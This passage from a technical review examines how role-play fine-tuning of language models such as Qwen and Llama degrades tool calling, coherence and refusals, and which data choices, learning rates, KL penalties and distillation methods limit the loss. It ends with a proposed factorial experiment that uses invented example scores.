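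Kalajdzievski avoided comparing separate models because their pre-training differs, which can matter more than their size. Even within one model family, the result can depend on how much each model learns from the new data. Ten million training tokens amount to one token per 700 weights in a 7B model but one per 7,200 in a 72B model, so the larger model might need to change less to fit them. But larger models usually learn more from the same number of examples. If forgetting follows learning as closely as it did in Kalajdzievski's experiments, a large model that fits narrow data very well could forget more. A fair test would compare models both after the same improvement on the new data and after the same number of updates.

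A difference in learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. Kuaishou's team used a rate of 0.00001 for roughly 310 updates. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024), which also trained for role-play, used a rate of 0.000002 for 300 updates. Each update in the Kuaishou run could therefore move the weights about five times as far. If a developer trained a small model at the higher rate and a large one at the lower rate, the large model would probably lose less general performance even if size made no difference.

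Results from LoRA may not apply to full fine-tuning, which Xu and colleagues and Kuaishou's team both used. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) focuses on full fine-tuning with data from a single domain, because LoRA usually fits the new data less well. Its setup is closer to those two studies, although its fine-tuning data are not role-play.

### The largest and newest models tested

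Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is the largest model covered here with a controlled comparison before and after role-play fine-tuning. It improved slightly after fine-tuning on AdaRPSet. The largest model with a reported loss in role-play is the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on a simple mixture of role-play and chit-chat. Its pass rate fell by 4.3 points over 300 dialogues, which is only about one standard error. All the clear losses in role-play were in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

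The newest model is Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. Kuaishou's team repeated its experiments on it and found no stable improvement, but published no scores, so it is unclear whether the model got worse or stayed the same. The team's explanation is that the model was already good at staying in character and the training dialogues had become outdated. The newest models with published scores before and after SFT are therefore the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Researchers also still study older models. In November 2026, *ACTOR* reported its clearest improvements for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

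## Choosing data and training methods that limit the loss

The surest way to avoid damage from fine-tuning is to prompt a general chat model instead. This is more practical than it was a few years ago, because these models now role-play well without further training.

### Prompting as the baseline

On AdaptiveBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 8.72 after training on AdaRPSet, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 8.70 with only a prompt. The reasoning models Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they reply, scored 8.88 and 9.14, while the best of Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 8.89. A developer who can run a larger or slower model may therefore gain more by switching models than by fine-tuning a small one.

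Adding instructions to the prompt does not always help. When four judges scored five commercial models with AdaptiveBench's short prompt and its longer, more restrictive one, the short prompt scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the judge in both exceptions. It gave the short-prompt versions much lower scores for compliance, though they were slightly ahead on the other eleven scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that too many restrictions leave an actor less able to adapt when a scene changes. They did not compare the two prompts on open models, and a 7B model may need more guidance than a commercial one.

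Zhao and colleagues found that adding a character profile to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's prompt raised its role-play score from 19.62 to 21.49, about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. This comparison probably understates the benefit of prompting, because the score measures word overlap with reference answers and fine-tuning directly teaches the model the wording of such answers.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when a prompt can't supply what the application needs. Kuaishou's team wanted a model that knew a novel's world, ran on a single consumer graphics card and gave stable replies without carefully tuned prompts. The team could also have searched notes for relevant facts and added them to the prompt, but published no comparison with that approach.

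With prompting and no further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 8.37 on these scenes, so its lower scores after training on Beyond Dialogue, Crab and CoSER can't be just a failure to learn. Training must have weakened an ability the model already had or made the model stop using it.

### Mixing in general data

A common remedy is to mix ordinary instruction data into the role-play data so that the model keeps training on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tried this with the base model Llama-3.1-8B, adding 22,425 random examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction-tuning data, to the 22,425 dialogues in AdaRPSet.

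The effects were small. The average on CharacterBench rose from 3.52 to 3.57, although engagement fell from 3.05 to 2.84. On AdaptiveBench, the average fell from 8.89 to 8.80. Compliance with instructions rose by 0.17, while the two scores for the surroundings fell the most, by 0.19 and 0.18. These changes are consistent with ordinary instruction data helping the model follow directions but diluting its practice with the four-part format.

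This experiment started from a base model, so it can't show whether general data protects an instruction-tuned one. It also tested only role-play, although general data should help most on other tasks.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models trained on Crab and CoSER did better on CharacterBench than the AdaRPSet version because both datasets contain large amounts of general instruction data. They trained one of those models, a Llama, on Crab themselves, so the explanation only works if their copy of Crab included the general data. Their Qwen version trained on Crab lost 1.49 points on AdaptiveBench. If it used the same copy, and that copy included the general data, mixing did not prevent the loss.

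But the paper doesn't explicitly state what the retrained versions contained, and the Crab-trained Llama's low compliance score raises doubts. It scored 7.54, compared with 9.16 for CoSER's released model and 9.66 for the version with Tulu 3. The RoleMRC study provides firmer evidence that mixing in general instructions is not enough. Its models lost accuracy in competition mathematics even though half of their training examples were general instructions.

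The presentation of general data may matter as much as their inclusion. In *PsyMem*, Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on dialogues from 539 novels and general conversations from the Pure-Dove dataset. In one version, they left the general conversations unchanged. In the other, a language model inferred each speaker's personality and values, wrote a profile and invented a scene for the conversation, but the replies stayed the same.

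| Starting checkpoint and general data | Character fidelity | Human-likeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 79.06 | 64.20 | 99.00 |
| With unchanged conversations | 80.51 | 70.80 | 82.20 |
| With conversations rewritten as role-play | 81.13 | 85.20 | 95.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 79.14 | 64.40 | 97.40 |
| With unchanged conversations | 81.63 | 86.60 | 93.40 |
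| With conversations rewritten as role-play | 82.64 | 87.60 | 96.20 |

Llama lost 16.8 points of coherence after training on the unchanged conversations but only 3.4 after training on the rewritten ones. Since the target replies were the same, the difference must come from the prompts. A model trained on the unchanged conversations can learn to reply sensibly when the prompt has no profile and to imitate disjointed novel dialogue when it has one. The rewritten conversations also require sensible replies to prompts with a profile. This supports the view that some of the damage is a habit tied to a kind of prompt rather than a lost ability.

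Qwen's character fidelity peaked with 1,500 rewritten conversations and declined with 3,000. Cheng and colleagues suspect that text from GPT models had begun to displace the novels' style. They ran no general tests, so the rewritten data may protect role-play while the unchanged data better protect mathematics or tool calling.

### Adding missing skills in a second stage

The *PsyMem* models trained in two stages. The first taught them to play a character from a profile and the dialogue so far. The second added memories, which were facts about the character retrieved from the novel and placed in the prompt, together with the rewritten general conversations. Both stages used LoRA. The second stage minimized

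$$\mathcal{L}=20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{role-play}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

If the two losses were equal, the general data would contribute less than 5% of the total loss. That was apparently enough to preserve most of the coherence.

Before training, Llama scored 83.20 for using memories correctly and Qwen scored 85.60. After role-play training without memory examples, they scored 44.20 and 53.00. With memory examples, they scored 90.20 and 91.80. If all the versions received the same retrieved facts during the test, as Cheng and colleagues' description suggests, role-play training made both instruction-tuned models much worse at a skill that the data left out.

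This suggests that missing situations can make a model worse, not just keep it from improving. The mechanism may be similar to a format mismatch, though. Every example without memories rewards the model for replying from the profile and dialogue alone, so it may learn to rely less on anything else in the prompt. Including a few examples of the missing skill seems to be an easy precaution.

The study doesn't show whether two stages are better than one. That would require a model trained on all the same data in a single mixed run.

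### Changing the weights less

LoRA and a low learning rate both limit how far training moves a model, but they also limit what it learns. Kuaishou's team reports, without giving scores, that a higher learning rate helped LoRA learn more of the novel's world. The model then overfitted, and the team saw no significant advantage over full fine-tuning. This is consistent with Kalajdzievski's finding that adapters of different sizes forget roughly the same amount once they have learned the same amount.

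Small weight updates don't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either, because the content of the training data can matter more than how far the weights move. In Beyond Dialogue, Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of Kuaishou's. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far the weights could move, and theirs was about a fifth of Kuaishou's. Yet their training lowered Qwen's acting score by 1.76 points, while Kuaishou's model kept to its characters slightly better than before.

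### Keeping risky outputs close to the original model

A more targeted approach lets the weights move but penalizes changes in what the model writes. Zhao and colleagues designed such a method to stop role-play training from eroding refusals. It first looks for training replies that might teach unsafe behavior, using the starting checkpoint with three different prompts. One has no system prompt, one has the character's profile, and one has the profile plus unsafe instructions. If *P*<sub>plain</sub>, *P*<sub>profile</sub> and *P*<sub>unsafe</sub> are the probabilities of a reply with each of these prompts, the reply gets two scores:

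$$s_1=\log\frac{P_{\text{profile}}}{P_{\text{plain}}},\qquad s_2=\log\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{plain}}}$$

The method flags a reply if its second score is higher than its first. Because *P*<sub>plain</sub> appears in both scores, the method flags replies that are more likely with the unsafe instructions added than with the profile alone. For example, it would flag one of Gaston's boasts if the boast had a log-probability of −42 with the profile and −40 with the unsafe instructions added. The method flagged 41% of Gaston's examples but only 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

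The model still trains on the flagged replies, but with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here 𝓛<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the new model and those of the starting checkpoint on the flagged examples, and λ sets its weight. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

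| Starting checkpoint | Plain harmful requests refused before | After SFT | After safety-aware training | Role-play score after SFT | Role-play score after safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06 | 72.97 | 87.08 | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31 | 81.31 | 91.98 | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10 | 91.44 | 95.15 | 28.58 | 28.69 |

The method avoided between 56% and 82% of the drop in refusals with almost no loss in role-play performance. It did better than SPPFT, an earlier method that limits how much training changes the weights linked to safety. With SPPFT, LLaMA refused 78.13% of the requests, and Gemma refused slightly fewer than after ordinary SFT.

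Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, although Zhao and colleagues credit their way of choosing examples. When they applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, LLaMA refused 82.86% of requests, achieving 70% of the full method's improvement over SFT. Applying it only to examples that the method had *not* flagged gave 82.26%. The random version also had a somewhat lower role-play score, 25.64, so careful selection helped with both refusals and role-play.

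The penalty improved refusals even though the examples were ordinary role-play questions, not harmful requests. This suggests that refusals decline partly because training shifts the model's behavior in general, not only because a few lines teach it to be rude or reckless. Applying the same penalty to prompts with tools might also protect tool calling, but the study did not test general abilities.

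### Distilling role-play into the original model

After SFT had halved the model's tool-calling score, Kuaishou's team first tried to improve the model with reinforcement learning. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it followed the format, had between 1 and 100 characters outside its action descriptions, and did not closely repeat an earlier sentence. Otherwise it earned 0. The score for suitable reply length rose from 81.76 to 98.50, but tool calling barely moved, from 12.53 to 12.55, because the reward included no training signal for tool use.

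The team then used this model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies, and the teacher's probabilities show which tokens to make more or less likely. In the first stage, each token *y<sub>t</sub>* that the student writes earns the reward

$$r_t=\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student give the token after the prompt and the reply so far. Suppose the student is playing Marta, the invented lighthouse keeper.

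| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| "tonight" | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.11 |
| "bolts" | 0.05 | 0.20 | +1.39 |

Training makes "Certainly" much less likely and "bolts" more likely. It hardly changes the probability of "tonight", on which the two models nearly agree. SFT would raise the probability of every token in a written example, including those the model already predicts well.

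This stage teaches style well but facts poorly. If the student gives the name of Marta's harbor a probability of 0.00001, it will write the name about once in 100,000 tries, so the teacher can almost never reward it. After the first stage, the student answered only 9.52% of questions about the novel's world.

The second stage therefore looks at the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, whether or not the student wrote them:

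$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }64}P_{\text{teacher}}(v)\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{P_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

If the teacher gives the harbor's name a probability of 0.8, that one token adds about 9.0 to the loss, which strongly pushes the student to learn it. The team used this loss only on prompts about the novel's world because it changes the student more strongly.

The teacher's predictions may be unreliable when the student has written something the teacher never would. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* addresses this by reducing the weight of later tokens as disagreement builds up, using max(0.05, *e*<sup>−0.1*c*</sup>), where *c* is the total divergence so far. A total of 5 gives a weight of 0.61, and a total of 30 or more gives the minimum of 0.05. The report credits this adjustment with restoring world knowledge, but the 8B model scored 32.86%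 with and without it. The 4B model improved from 17.14% to 20.00%.

| Model | Trained from | Tool calling | Makes no call when none fits | Questions about the novel's world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | – | 24.83 | 79.69 | 1.90 |
| SFT | original | 12.53 | 8.96 | 38.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | SFT model | 12.55 | 9.00 | 34.29 |
| Distillation, first stage | original | 24.83 | 81.64 | 9.52 |
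| Distillation, second stage | first-stage model | 24.78 | 81.62 | 32.86 |

The final model kept nearly all of the original's tool calling and most of the teacher's knowledge. The student began as the undamaged model, so distillation prevented the loss rather than repairing it. The final model may still be slightly worse at requests that need several calls to different functions, where the score fell from 89.00 to 83.50, a drop of about 1.6 standard errors if the test has 200 items.

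Why the method worked is less clear. The teacher almost never made two calls, so training should have discouraged a second call wherever the student tried one. The student probably kept the skill because few of the distillation prompts required it, but the team doesn't report how many prompts included a list of functions. The learning rate, a tenth of the rate used for SFT, may also have helped. To isolate the benefit of learning from the student's own replies, the team could have trained another copy of Qwen3-8B by SFT on the teacher's replies to the same prompts, at the same low rate.

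### Whether learning from its own outputs protects a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a general reason why reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting than SFT. It tends to find solutions that stay close to the starting model in KL divergence.

Suppose a model gives an in-character reply 20% of the time, spread evenly over ten good replies, and a developer wants to raise this to 80%. The smallest change makes each good reply four times as likely and keeps their relative proportions the same, which gives a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. SFT on just one of the ten replies could also reach 80% by making that reply dominate, but the divergence would be 2.67. Real SFT data contain many different replies, so the difference between the two divergences is usually smaller.

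A theorem in *TMS* (2026) connects this distance to forgetting. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, the average score on a test can't change by more than the average of √(2*D*), where *D* is the KL divergence between the new and original models' answers to a test question. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 20 percentage points. At 0.5 the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out, and a 100-token answer reaches 0.5 with a divergence of only 0.005 per token. The theorem is a good reason to track KL divergence, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee.

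*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics with many different settings. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the models diverged further from their starting versions, but the drops were smaller in larger models.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an earlier task has an upper bound that depends on the divergence measured on text from that task. The choice of text matters to a role-play developer because a model could stay close to its starting checkpoint in ordinary conversation and still move far from it whenever the prompt lists tools. The paper describes measuring divergence on earlier tasks as impractical for large-scale training, partly because the old data may be private, but a developer with an open 8B model can easily run the original and fine-tuned versions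 on a few hundred tool-calling prompts.

Reinforcement learning also keeps a model close to its starting point, including any damage it already has. For example, Kuaishou's run started from the SFT model and kept that model's poor tool calling.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studied a distillation method in which a model writes its own replies and learns from a teacher, which is a copy of itself with extra information in the prompt. The model receives corrections on its own replies, but the teacher determines what it moves toward. The paper proves that this can take the model further from its starting point than the success rate requires. Kuaishou's student model faced the same risk while learning from a damaged teacher.

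Other evidence suggests that the source of the replies matters less than the size of the updates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on the student's own outputs with distillation on other text, using the same loss and learning rate. Training on the student's own outputs gave no consistent advantage, and in tests on a number game it led to slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. In one setting, lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, with similar accuracy on the new task.

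These findings make the low learning rate a plausible explanation for Kuaishou's success, though number games are very different from role-play. A developer with limited time should try ordinary SFT at several lower rates before building a distillation pipeline. The models should be compared at the same level of role-play quality rather than after the same number of updates.

### An experiment to separate the three mismatches

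None of these remedies shows which mismatch caused the losses on AdaptiveBench. Changing one feature of the data at a time would help identify it, but Xu and colleagues suggest that the three mismatches make a model brittle together, and testing that requires trying every combination of them.

A developer could begin with a few thousand stories like Marta's, each with several speakers, a change of scene and all four kinds of text. A language model would then rewrite each story to produce eight datasets, one for every combination of three choices:

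- speech only, or speech with thoughts, actions and surroundings
- two speakers, or several
- one fixed scene, or a scene that changes

All eight versions should have the same number of tokens in their target responses. Removing thoughts and descriptions of surroundings would shorten the responses, so the speech in those versions would have to be longer. The profiles, number of dialogues, learning rate and number of updates should also match.

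The developer would train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset, then test all eight trained models and the untrained checkpoint in new scenes with all the demanding features. Suppose the untrained checkpoint scores 8.4 and the trained models get these invented scores.

| Training data | Two speakers, fixed scene | Two speakers, changing scene | Several speakers, fixed scene | Several speakers, changing scene |
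|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| All four kinds of text | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

The effect of format is the average of the bottom row minus the average of the top row, 8.4 − 7.3 = 1.1. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the number of speakers and 0.3 for scene changes, so format would be the main problem in this example.

The mismatches also appear to make each other worse. In the table, adding scene changes raises the score by an average of 0.5 when the training data have two speakers, but by only 0.1 when they have several. This suggests that practice with either kind of complexity partly makes up for a lack of the other. If the effects of the mismatches just added up, the gains would be the same in both cases.

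With 100 dialogues per model and a standard deviation of 0.8, each main effect compares 400 dialogues with 400 others and has a standard error of about 0.06. Differences between training runs add to this error, so the developer should train at least two copies of the model on each dataset, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

The cost would be manageable. Xu and colleagues paid about $168 to generate their synthetic stories. Testing one model on 100 dialogues took roughly 10 million input tokens, about three quarters of them used by the scene manager, which rereads the dialogue before every decision. Fixing the order of speakers and the scene changes in advance would remove the need for the manager and give every model the same test.

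Each model should also play some scenes in the format it learned, to separate a lost habit from a lost ability.

The developer should also save each model several times during training and run a short set of general tests on every saved version.

| Test | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| Requests that need one tool call, several, or none | a habit of always making the same number of calls |
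| Written answers to mathematics and instruction-following prompts | lost skill, or a habit of short or in-character replies |
| Multiple-choice questions scored by probability | lost knowledge, since the model doesn't have to write an answer |
| Harmful and harmless requests | weaker refusals, or refusing too much |
| KL divergence from the starting checkpoint on the same prompts | a wider change that the scores may not show yet |

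If written answers got worse within the first few hundred updates while multiple-choice scores held steady, the model would probably have learned a new format before losing any knowledge, as mT5 did when it began answering everything with "True" or "False".

Developers should also use these tests, rather than the loss on held-out role-play examples, to choose which version to keep. They could set a limit, such as a drop of no more than two points on any general test, and keep the best role-play model that stays within it. If no version qualified, they could repeat the run with the best dataset and one remedy at a time, beginning with a lower learning rate because it is the easiest to try.
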